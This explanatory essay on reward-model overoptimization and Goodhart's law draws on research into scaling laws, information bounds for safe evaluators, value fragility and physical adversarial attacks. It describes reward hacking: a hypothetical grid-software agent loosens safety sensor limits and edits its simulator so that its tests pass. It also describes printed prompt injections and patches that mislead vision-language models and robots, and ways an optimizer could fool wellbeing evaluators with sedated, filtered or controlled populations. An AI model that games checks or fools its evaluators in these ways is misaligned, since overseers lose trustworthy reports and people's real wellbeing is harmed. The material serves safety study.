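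*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyzes two cases without assuming that true value and error are independent. In the first, the two are normally distributed and correlated, and true value varies more than the error. Selecting harder for the score then keeps increasing true value. In the second, true value can't fall below zero, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where true value is smallest. Selecting harder then drives true value toward zero. In one version, each doubling of the required score cuts expected true value to a quarter. Oddly, true value falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the heaviness of the tail isn't enough to predict the effect of selection.

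Something like the second case could plausibly happen with wellbeing. Suppose an evaluator relies on what people say about their lives, and most people answer honestly, but a few harsh governments punish anyone who complains. The most positive reports may then come from some of the worst places to live. An optimizer that searches for positive reports would learn to copy those places.

### Measuring the decline

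Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the founding measurement of overoptimization in their 2022 paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This *gold evaluator* labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written requests, and they trained smaller evaluators, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of the small evaluators and used the gold evaluator to check whether the answers had improved. The gold score rose and then fell, while the small evaluator's score kept rising.

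Two formulas fit the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the baseline, and R the improvement in gold score. Then

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the evaluator. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at the start, and β measures how strongly the evaluator's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the baseline at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at about best-of-150 and the return to baseline at about best-of-24,000,000. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the baseline at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

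Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). But the formula holds only for averages over many questions. On one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected "A sponge". Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, which the gold evaluator rated well below the sponge, and best-of-30,000 selected a pothole, which it rated slightly above the sponge.

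Larger evaluators had a smaller β, so quality peaked at a higher level and a greater divergence. More training data also helped, though less regularly, and evaluators trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at nearly the same divergence. Reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence in nats is hard to interpret without knowing the method.

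Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because the gold score would then rise whenever the small evaluator's score did. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike the training examples. For instance, if longer answers were always better in training, the evaluator might keep giving them higher scores long after extra length had stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores, so they also suspect that the errors depend on true quality. They acknowledge that the evaluators in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

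Optimization can also reduce true quality when there is no separate evaluator. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and the formula from reinforcement learning fitted the curve. When training allowed the models to move far from that point, they often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

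### How far more data raises the peak

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply the missing rule for the amount of training data. They took 1,000 requests that people had put to chatbots, had a language model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers into 300,000 comparisons, which a gold evaluator with 70 billion parameters labelled. They then trained evaluators with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on amounts of data ranging from 600 comparisons to the full set. They tested each evaluator on 128 new requests with 8,192 answers each, using best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached.

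This peak grew in proportion to the square root of log M, plus a constant, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest evaluators, this accounted for 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. Its curve has nearly the same shape as that of its square root between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and statistical tests favoured the square root of log M only for the two larger evaluator sizes. The pattern also held, though with a looser fit, when a third of the labels differed from the gold evaluator's real preference. It held too when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that reinforcement learning approximates.

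The rule has a theory behind it. Aouad and colleagues model each possible answer as having a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any one request makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. If K is the KL divergence allowed, the average gain over the baseline is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

This bound holds for any evaluator trained on the data, and it combines two limits. The first comes from the search, because a shift of K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given request. The comparisons provide no information about other answers, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the optimizer finds the top answer among 2pM normal draws.

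The second ceiling rises very slowly. With σ = 1 and pM = 1,000,000, it is √(2 × log 2,000,001), or about 5.4. Ten times as much data raises it to about 5.8. Doubling the ceiling to 10.8 would take a pM of about 8 × 10^24. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, an evaluator can come within a constant factor of the combined limit. They conclude that the allowed divergence should grow in step with log(pM). At a pM of one million, the two ceilings meet at 14.5 nats, and searching further can't raise the limit.

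The formula gives the best possible case, a ceiling that levels off. Real quality often falls, and the formula doesn't predict the harm from optimizing too far. It also assumes a normal distribution, but the gold scores the researchers plotted for four of their requests all had a longer tail on the low side. Finally, p has to stand for everything an evaluator can learn from one request that helps with another, and nobody can measure that directly for people's lives.

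### From short answers to people's lives

If a wellbeing evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, or largest where people are doing badly, selecting the highest scores will go wrong for the same reasons it does with text. The curves measured in text experiments are much harder to apply to wellbeing. The experiments with gold evaluators use a stronger model's scores as the true quality, so they measure only how far a weaker model departs from it. If both models overrate the same flattering answer, the experiment counts it as a success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

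The searches also stayed close to what the language model would ordinarily write. The largest chose among 60,000 of its answers. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down once systems can manipulate their evaluators. A system that rearranged how people live could reach situations whose probability under any baseline is practically zero. The best-of-n formula predicts an unlimited loss that far from the baseline, but only because it extends a fitted parabola, which keeps falling, into a range nobody has measured.

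Wellbeing scores often have a fixed range, such as 0 to 10, which limits how large an error can be. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents the failure they describe. A simpler problem remains, because many of the situations that score 10 may do so by mistake. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is truly excellent and scores 10, while one in 1,000 is mediocre and scores 10 by mistake. A hard search will nearly always find a situation that scores 10, but ten times out of eleven that situation will be mediocre.

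## How much information a safe evaluator would need

Developers could remove an evaluator's mistakes by teaching it more about which situations are good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a minimum amount of information, in bits, that an evaluator must contain before a highly capable optimizer can safely maximize its score. The paper argues that this minimum is prohibitively large in complex environments. The proof holds under its assumptions, but it is much less clear whether the minimum is large for human wellbeing.

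### Two kinds of ignorance

The paper bases its definition of catastrophe on a comparison between two robots, neither of which has any information about what people want. The first is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, and it falls over and does little else. The second is superintelligent and maximizes the output of a different untrained network, which turns camera images into scores. The second robot is dangerous because it is competent enough to rearrange the world into whatever the network scores highly, which is very unlikely to be anything people value.

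In symbols, an outcome o is a full record of what happens. Its true value r\*(o) lies between −1 and 1. Marklund and colleagues define it by the designer's preferences, so for a designer who wants people to do well it is true wellbeing. The score r̂(o), which they call the proxy reward, depends only on the outcome and not on how the system brought it about. The optimizer knows how the world works and follows the plan with the highest expected score. Three levels of average true value matter:

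- V₀ is the best that any plan can achieve if nobody uses information about the world or about values to choose it. The paper treats it as the value of things as they stand before anyone deploys the AI.
- V̄ is the best that an optimizer can achieve by maximizing a score that contains no such information. The paper takes V̄ to be close to zero, and far below V₀.
- V† is a safety threshold between the two. An average below V† counts as catastrophic.

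How bad a result must be to count as "catastrophic" therefore depends on V†. It need only be slightly worse than the present if V† is set near V₀, but must be nearly worthless if V† is set low.

The paper's practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Developers could patch either trick after noticing it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to rule out in advance.

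### The bound

Their first theorem states that if maximizing the score gives an average true value of at least V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information between score and true value, which is how many bits of information the evaluator has about what is good. If its developers convey their values in a message of fixed length, such as a set of labelled comparisons, the message must be at least that many bits long.

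On the right, p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a system that knows its environment could produce exactly that outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. The function D is the KL divergence between two biased coins:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that which outcomes are attainable is independent of which are good.

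A simplified case, adapted from the paper, explains both factors. Suppose every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, one in a hundred is worth 1, and all the outcomes are divided at random among a billion menus. Only one menu will be attainable, and the developers must finish the evaluator before they learn which. The optimizer then takes the outcome on that menu that the evaluator scores highest.

An evaluator with no information picks a good outcome 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% on one menu takes at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.01), or about 2.3 bits. Because values are independent, information about one menu doesn't help with any other, so the developers have to supply these bits for all billion menus. Supplying more information about some menus and less about others wouldn't reduce the total, because D rises faster and faster as accuracy improves. The total is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes.

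The standard deviation of the true value under an uninformed score is σ̄. The σ̄/2 term is included because the proof counts negative values as zero, which raises the average to at most V̄ + σ̄/2. The example has no negative values, so its comparison level is 0.01.

The 290 megabytes is not a prohibitive amount of data. An evaluator with 4 billion parameters, like the largest that Aouad and colleagues trained, takes up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Collecting the information from labels alone would be harder. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so developers would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues used at most 300,000. But language models also learn from terabytes of human writing, much of which is about what people want and what makes them miserable.

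### How rare good outcomes would have to be

Marklund and colleagues give a far larger figure for their coding agent. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the evaluator would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how many bits it takes to single out *some* good outcome, not on how many it takes to describe one in full. The rarer good outcomes are, the more bits it takes to single one out. If one in a hundred is good, it takes about 6.6 bits.

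With the threshold at 0.5 and attainability at one in a billion, the minimum grows slowly as good outcomes become rarer.

| Share of outcomes that are good | Bits per menu | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in 10^12 | 19 | 2.4 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10^100 | 165 | 21 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10^4,800 | 8,000 | 1 terabyte |

Singling out one good outcome would take a terabyte of information only if good outcomes were as rare as one in a number with about 2.4 trillion zeros.

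Worlds with flourishing people might be that rare among all possible arrangements of matter. Each independent yes-or-no condition that a good outcome has to meet halves the share, and a living body depends on the positions of far more than a trillion atoms. An uninformed score would not tend to favour arrangements that contain people. But among situations that do contain living people, good lives are common enough that most readers will know someone who has one. Nearly all the information would therefore be needed to specify that there are people, and very little to specify that they are doing well. A machine that has learned what a person is can apply that knowledge to every outcome. The theorem rules this out, because under its independence assumption nothing learned about one outcome applies to another.

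### When one outcome is evidence about another

Taken literally, the independence assumption means that knowing a village is thriving gives you no information about an otherwise identical village where one coin landed differently. The assumption also inflates the factor 1/p. Suppose each outcome records 1,000 coin tosses that no plan can influence. Every outcome's attainability is then at most 2^−1000, so the minimum information needed exceeds 10^301 bits, even though the tosses don't matter to anyone.

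Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their second theorem relaxes the assumption. It sorts outcomes into groups whose true values are independent of each other, and every outcome in a group has the same true value. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable group, meaning the chance of ending up anywhere inside it. The coin tosses no longer matter, because a group can include every way they might land.

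According to the paper, the minimum is still probably huge. The paper considers a deterministic world in which the members of a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, so a group is no easier to reach than any one of its members. If each member instead has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, a group of a billion contains at least one attainable member about 63% of the time. The minimum then falls from 2.3 billion bits to fewer than four.

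Human lives probably fall somewhere between these cases. A famine rules out most good lives at once. But people can live well in a fishing village or a large city, with or without a religion, so an obstacle to one kind of good life often leaves others possible. If one group consists of all the outcomes in which people flourish, a capable system could probably reach that group from most starting points that resemble the present. The theorem's other assumption also looks too pessimistic here. People formed their preferences in the world they live in, so what they value is more likely to be attainable than an outcome picked at random.

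A model with a real concept of wellbeing would sort outcomes into roughly these groups, and there is some reason to expect models to have such a concept. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that early in their development, current models train on a vast amount of human writing and so need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness. This makes those concepts more likely to shape the models' motivations, though he adds that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

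Even so, a small minimum would not prove that an evaluator is safe. The theorem gives a necessary amount of information, which may not be sufficient. It also assumes the grouping is known, so it doesn't count the bits needed to learn it. If a trained evaluator groups a hall of lifelike mannequins with a hall of happy people, an optimizer may well choose the mannequins. We can't tell from the number of bits whether a search would find such a mistake.

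### Searching less, or teaching later

The paper's third theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, gives a more hopeful result. The optimizer starts from P₀, a random choice among the best uninformed plans, and seeks a high score after a penalty of β is subtracted for each nat of divergence from P₀, as in the common training method. The optimization pressure is λ = 1/β. According to the theorem, even if the evaluator may contain only a tiny amount of information, some evaluator within that limit and some λ above zero will give an average true value higher than V₀. When the numbers of plans and outcomes are finite, the only further condition is that some of the best uninformed plans might turn out to be better than others.

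The proof uses an evaluator whose score is a small multiple of true value plus random noise. The smaller the multiple, the less information the score contains about true value. As λ rises from zero, average true value initially increases at a rate equal to the multiple times the average variance in true value among the starting plans. This rate is positive, so slight optimization pressure helps. This fits Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which quality rose before it declined. But the theorem proves only that a helpful evaluator exists. It doesn't establish whether every weak evaluator would help, how large the gain would be, or how much pressure is too much.

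Marklund and colleagues also suggest continuing to teach the evaluator while the system operates. People could react to what the system does, and the system could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. Their first two theorems don't cover this, because they assume that the developers finish the evaluator before the optimizer learns about its environment. In the menu example, if the developers could wait until they knew which menu was attainable, the information required would fall from about 2.3 billion bits to about 2.3 bits. In practice, people would have to recognize a good outcome before the system brought it about, and the system would have to wait for their answer. The paper does not establish when continual teaching would prevent catastrophe.

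### The claim that value is fragile

The idea that an evaluator must be almost perfect is older than these theorems. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality will contain almost nothing of worth. He imagined a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays one optimized experience forever. Another mind wants the feeling of discovery or love but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind it. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He claimed that several such omissions would be ruinous, not that every omission would be.

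The damage an error does depends partly on how the parts of a good future combine. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) discusses value as a product of factors. If there were ten factors and each reached 90% of its best level, the product would be 35% of the maximum, but if any factor were zero, the product would be zero. Yudkowsky's examples all involve a factor at zero, and Katja Grace has objected that they are very specific ways of being slightly wrong.

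Carlsmith looked for a general argument behind the examples in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), and the closest he found was extremal Goodhart, taken to its limit. If a powerful optimizer searches far enough from familiar options, a top score on a slightly wrong measure is no evidence of true value, so the chosen outcome should be about as good as a random one. This is the informal counterpart of V̄, the value of maximizing an unrelated score. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the measure stops tracking true value. The first theorem doesn't provide one, because it treats outcomes as independent and so assumes that familiar cases carry no information about unfamiliar ones.

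Carlsmith's main doubt is that the argument applies just as well to people. It implies that two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure should regard each other's ideal futures as worthless, and that someone whose values shift a little after reading a book should regard their former self's ideal future the same way. He thinks that many people, given such power, would create a far better future than a universe of paperclips. If so, some differences in values don't make a future worthless, though he grants that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another. This matters for evaluators because the people who label their training examples also disagree. If values had to match exactly, an evaluator that perfectly copied one careful person would still be a disaster for everyone else.

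There are also clear exceptions. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, notes that someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering could be fairly content with a universe of paperclips or rocks. A system that gives some weight to what others value may also leave them well off, especially if its other goals need few resources. He also suspects that slightly wrong values lead to bad outcomes only when the optimization is extreme. An AI with a slightly odd concept of helpfulness might behave much like a properly helpful one until it searches very hard or considers options very far from familiar ones.

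By 2025 Carlsmith still had not seen a rigorous justification for fragility. For the sake of argument, though, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that long-term goals that aren't exactly right lead to a roughly valueless world if a system optimizes them hard enough. Carlsmith hopes AIs won't need such goals. He suspects that correctly labelling an unusual photograph of a cat takes a less accurate concept of "cat" than producing the most cat-like image possible. By the same reasoning, an evaluator might be good enough to reject bad plans even if maximizing its score would be dangerous.

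## Whether real people and objects can be arranged to fool an evaluator

In the panda example, the search changed the numbers in an image file directly. An optimizer that acts on people and objects has to arrange them so that a camera, survey or other instrument produces a high-scoring record. Marklund and colleagues' theorems use a single number for the chance of reaching an outcome, which the researchers don't estimate for any real case. The most direct evidence comes from attempts to fool vision systems with printed patterns, stickers and coloured light.

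### From pixels to objects

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, explain why it is harder to fool a classifier by altering an object than by altering the pixels of an image. A camera records an object from changing distances and angles, in changing light. Someone who alters a road sign can't also alter what is behind it. A change too faint for the camera to register has no effect, and printers don't reproduce colours exactly.

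Researchers get around these obstacles by building them into the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, choose a range of conditions T, such as poses, lighting and printing errors, and then look for the surface pattern x′ that maximizes the average, over conditions t drawn from T, of

log P(target | t(x′)) − λ d(t(x′), t(x))

Here x is the object's original pattern, and t(x′) is the picture a camera would take of the altered object under conditions t. P is the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen wrong label, d is the visible difference between pictures of the original and altered objects, and λ sets the penalty for visible changes. At each step, a program renders the object under a batch of random conditions and adjusts the pattern to improve the average, so a pattern that works from only one angle scores badly.

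Athalye and colleagues used the method to print a toy turtle that a standard classifier would label as a rifle. They photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labeled 82% of the photographs as a rifle, 16% as some other wrong object, and 2% as a turtle. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso did so in 59% of its photographs. Covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change to the object, and the method isn't guaranteed to work outside the chosen range.

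Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 test positions, and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled while driving towards it. But they had full access to the classifier and cropped each image to the sign by hand. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts the dispute over these experiments. Lu and colleagues had argued that physical attacks were hard to achieve, and later showed that the stickers did not fool leading detectors, which must locate a sign in a scene as well as identify it. Eykholt's group then extended its method to one such detector.

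### Tests on recent systems

Much of the newer work targets vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. Developers who wanted an evaluator to watch people would probably start from one of these. Printed signs can mislead these models very effectively. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put printed instructions on everyday objects, such as paper bags and posters, in view of a small vehicle steered by a model. Six models followed the instructions in 80% to 98% of trials. With GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five metres, and from 93% head-on to 12% at an angle of 60 degrees. These models date from about 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

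Patterns without a readable message have worked less often. *PhysPatch* (2025) tests a patch that covers about 1% of an image and is meant to make a model report a stop sign that isn't there. The patch was designed using other models, then tried on four well-known ones in ten street scenes each. It succeeded in 15 of 40 attempts when it was added by editing the pixels, and in 8 of 40 when it was printed and photographed.

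Coloured light can also fool models. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) searched for the most misleading triangle of light to shine on a scene, adjusting only nine numbers for its position, size, shape and colour. In edited images, the triangle cut one model's accuracy from 93% to 11%. The researchers also produced triangles with a flashlight, a paper cutout and a plastic sheet, and models mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. The camera stood on a tripod and each video lasted only five to seven seconds, so this is weak evidence about effects that have to last.

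The largest effects have been on robots controlled by models that choose movements from camera images. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an 18-centimetre printed square facing the camera cut an arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patterned ball, six centimetres across, that disrupted a two-armed robot. These attacks only had to make a task fail, whereas an optimizer seeking a high score has to cause an error in a particular direction, as happened with the turtle. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) comes closer to this, with a printed patch that drove a real arm to a position the researchers had chosen and held it there until they removed the patch.

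Larger models do not seem to be safer. *RedPhys* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tested 13 models with questions about digitally altered images of driving, robot handling and similar scenes. On unaltered images, the models got about 33% of the questions wrong. PhysPatch's method, which changes only one region of the image, left the error rate at 33.0%. The strongest method of altering the whole image raised it to 54.6%, though merely blending in a second picture raised it to 44.8%. An attacker who can change only part of a scene is therefore much less effective, at least against a model whose inner workings are secret.

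### Why such patterns work

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to patterns that help to classify ordinary images, but that people don't notice and small changes can disrupt. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay, describes their most striking evidence. Suppose someone alters photographs of birds until a classifier labels them bicycles, and photographs of bicycles until it labels them birds. A new model trained only on these pictures and labels does well on ordinary photographs of birds and bicycles. The shapes in its training pictures never matched their labels, so it must have learned from the hidden patterns. People may be able to notice some of these patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that volunteers guessed the computer's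 label at well above chance for most of the images in one set of tests.

An evaluator of wellbeing could easily pick up patterns like these. If pleasant clips are often holiday videos, a certain kind of sunlight may predict pleasantness, and an optimizer could reproduce that light in a scene where no one is on holiday. Training on more clips of the same kind wouldn't help, because the light would still predict pleasantness in them.

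A second explanation is geometric. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues used artificial data consisting of points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, one network trained on a million points made no mistakes on 10 million random points. But its boundary between the spheres was wrong along most of its axes, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres.

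In high dimensions, rare errors can also be close to almost every input. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) uses the fact that nearly every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to any set that isn't too small. Suppose a classifier's errors cover a thousandth of a sphere with radius 1. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, if the errors form one round patch, only about 0.17% of the surface is inside the patch or within 0.02 of it. In 150,000 dimensions, about the number of values in a small colour photograph, more than 99.99% of the surface is that close to an error, whatever shape the errors take. Real photographs don't cover a sphere evenly, so this is only suggestive.

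Those short steps generally change every coordinate slightly, which is easy in a file and practically impossible with a printer. That is a reason to expect fewer physical attacks than digital ones, but Zhao and colleagues' triangle of light shows that nine adjustable numbers can sometimes be enough. An optimizer of wellbeing can also get a high score by exploiting errors in how the model judges worlds that look nothing like the present one, whereas the altered panda image still had to look like a panda.

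### Meaningless triggers and hollow lives

The patterns described so far are triggers, which raise a score but mean nothing to people. Suppose a certain wallpaper raises an evaluator's score for any room. An optimizer could paper every bedroom in the country. The wallpaper itself wouldn't make anyone's life better or worse, but people would be harmed by neglect because the effort would go into wallpaper instead of medicine or housing.

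A state can also be hollow, meaning that it has real signs of wellbeing, the ones people themselves rely on, but lacks something that matters. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a technical parallel. It returns to the two spheres with a classifier that uses only some of the coordinates. If those stay fixed while the others change, a point can move from one sphere to the other without changing the classifier's output. An evaluator shown a hollow state likewise fails to respond to something important, whereas a trigger makes it respond to something irrelevant.

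Permanently sedated people who smile are the simplest candidate. The evaluator receives pictures of relaxed faces, with no tears or complaints. A silent 14-second clip of them might look like people dozing on a beach, and human labellers could make the same mistake. The error then comes from a misleading record, which is the term J(o) − J(x) in the earlier equation. An hour of video would show that nobody ever gets up, and a conversation or a blood test would reveal the sedation. But longer observation helps only if the evaluator treats prolonged inactivity as a bad sign. An evaluator that scores each clip separately and averages the results would still be just as wrong after 50 years of video. If the drug also causes intense pleasure, some hedonists would deny that the evaluator has made an error.

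A population selected for cheerfulness is harder to detect, because the people in it really are cheerful. Suppose eight people in a village rate their lives 8 out of 10 and two rate theirs 2, for an average of 6.8. If the system sends the two unhappy people away, the average rises to 8, but nobody is better off. The evaluator may judge every remaining villager correctly and go wrong only because its record omits the two who left. Watching the remaining villagers for longer would therefore just confirm the score. Sensors where the other two now live would expose the trick, as would a list of former residents.

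The system could instead influence who is born, favouring people with a cheerful temperament. Nobody would be missing from the record. These people might report high satisfaction in cramped housing with few friends, and brain scans would confirm that they felt fine. To learn how much of the score came from temperament, someone would have to improve their circumstances and see whether the score changed. A hedonist could accept the score as correct, while an objective list theorist would say that these people lack real goods. If well-informed labellers sided with the hedonist, the objective list theorist would attribute the error to the labellers' standard, the J(x) − W(x) term.

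In the third case, people follow full daily routines but have no real choices. They eat breakfast with friends, do useful work, exercise, play music and have dinner with their families. All of this really happens, and it would score well on most lists of what makes a life good, but the system has planned each day and quietly removed every alternative. The evaluator mistakenly scores the activities as if people had chosen them. Labellers who watched the same video would probably make the same mistake. Whether they would object once they knew about the planning depends on how much they value choice.

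Years of observation might reveal that nobody ever changes jobs or moves away, but not if the system schedules job changes and moves as well. More cameras wouldn't help much, since they record what people do and not what they could have done. John Locke made a similar point in the seventeenth century with a man who gladly stays in a room, unaware that someone has locked the door, and behaves just as he would if it were open. Finding out whether people could refuse the plan requires an experiment in which somebody tries to refuse it and an outsider watches what happens.

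### How much physics and duration rule out

The best evidence that physical tricks are fragile comes from tests on cars sold to the public. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published methods of hiding road signs from four popular car models. The cars' software was secret, so they designed the patterns using publicly available detectors. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers was 51.6%.

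Wang and colleagues think memory is one major reason. Three of the cars, after detecting a sign for as little as one second, still registered it a minute after the researchers removed it. To hide a sign from such a car, a pattern has to work whenever the car could detect the sign, while a fake sign has to work only once. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted every attack and both successful patterns fooled a car that had it.

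A human life gives an evaluator far more chances to detect a problem. A camera that checks on someone once a minute for 50 years makes about 26 million observations. If a disguise had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing at each observation, it would still fail about 26 times, and an evaluator that permanently recorded any sign of distress would catch it. An evaluator that permanently raised its score after one joyful moment would be easy to fool. Other kinds of evidence make deception harder still. Someone who is doing well tends to show it in their health, friendships and work as well as their face, so a deceiver has to fake all of these consistently. With enough independent evidence, the easiest way to get a high score might be to make people's lives go well.

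This argument holds only if the failures are independent. The sedated patient smiles at every check for the same reason, so later checks add almost nothing to the first. Athalye and colleagues designed their turtle to fool a classifier under many conditions, so its successes also had a common cause.

The experimenters also faced limits that a powerful optimizer would not. Wang and colleagues couldn't examine the cars' software, and most of the other researchers wanted small or inconspicuous changes. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, attackers who could see inside the model made it fail on every task, with both simulated and physical patches. Attackers without that access made it fail 86.0% of the time with simulated patches and 79.3% with physical ones. The model failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary one. A system that an evaluator rewards can at least learn from the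 scores it receives, and it might have years to do so.

Such a system could also change much more than the surface of an object. It could redesign buildings, medicine, work and family life together, so experiments with one printed patch are weak evidence of what it could arrange. One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* suggests that a superintelligence optimizing the universe might have to be modelled as "allowed to do anything", which is an overstatement because even a superintelligence has to obey physics.

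Physical conditions limit triggers much more than they limit hollow lives. A printed pattern may stop working when viewed at 60 degrees or in poor light, but cheerful people look cheerful from any angle, and a full daily routine still looks full after 20 years. A system with enough control over people could create and maintain hollow lives fairly easily. Whether it would do so depends on how the evaluator scores them against the best lives that are not hollow.

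## Whether better evaluators keep pace with better optimizers

Advances such as larger networks, more data and longer reasoning strengthen evaluators as well as optimizers, and developers can retrain an evaluator on each error that a search uncovers. By the time a system could reshape people's lives, its evaluator might therefore have few errors left to exploit. Hibbard made an early version of this reply when he argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build a recognizer it would not fool. Gao and colleagues' results give it some support, since their larger evaluators withstood more optimization.

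The opposing view is that evaluation is harder than optimization, because a single error in any state the search might choose is enough for the search to exploit. If a search examines ten times as many randomly chosen states, the evaluator's errors have to become ten times rarer to keep the risk of finding one about the same. A real search may also find errors more readily than random sampling, because a slightly overrated state can lead it to a badly overrated one.

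*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organization FAR.AI, argues that training a system to get high scores from an evaluator directly rewards the system for exploiting that evaluator. The risk is lower if developers use the evaluator only to check a finished system, because that system never learned from the scores. The essay gives subjective estimates of a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never will. "Solved" here means only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

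### A supervisor that knows what the planner knows

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has defended a version of the optimistic view in which one network serves as both planner and supervisor. The planner proposes actions and is rewarded according to how people, with help from AI, judge the consequences. The supervisor answers people's questions about those plans and is rewarded for accuracy. Both roles use the same data and much of the same internal machinery. People check only a random sample of the planner's decisions, but if the checks are good enough, any action that the planner predicts people would reject on reflection has a low expected reward. Christiano therefore asks critics to explain how the planner could cope with an unfamiliar situation in which the supervisor failed.

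Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, objects that developers can't safely train a supervisor on real examples of the most dangerous plans. He adds that a planner may do part of its thinking outside the network, for instance by keeping notes on the internet or using other programs. Christiano replies that the supervisor can give a low reward to any risky-looking use of a tool, and that it sees the same results from the tool as the planner does. Alfour still expects the consequences of plans to become harder to foresee as the whole system grows more complex. Christiano also acknowledges that the network might use some knowledge when it plans but not when it answers questions, and much of his research is about closing that gap.

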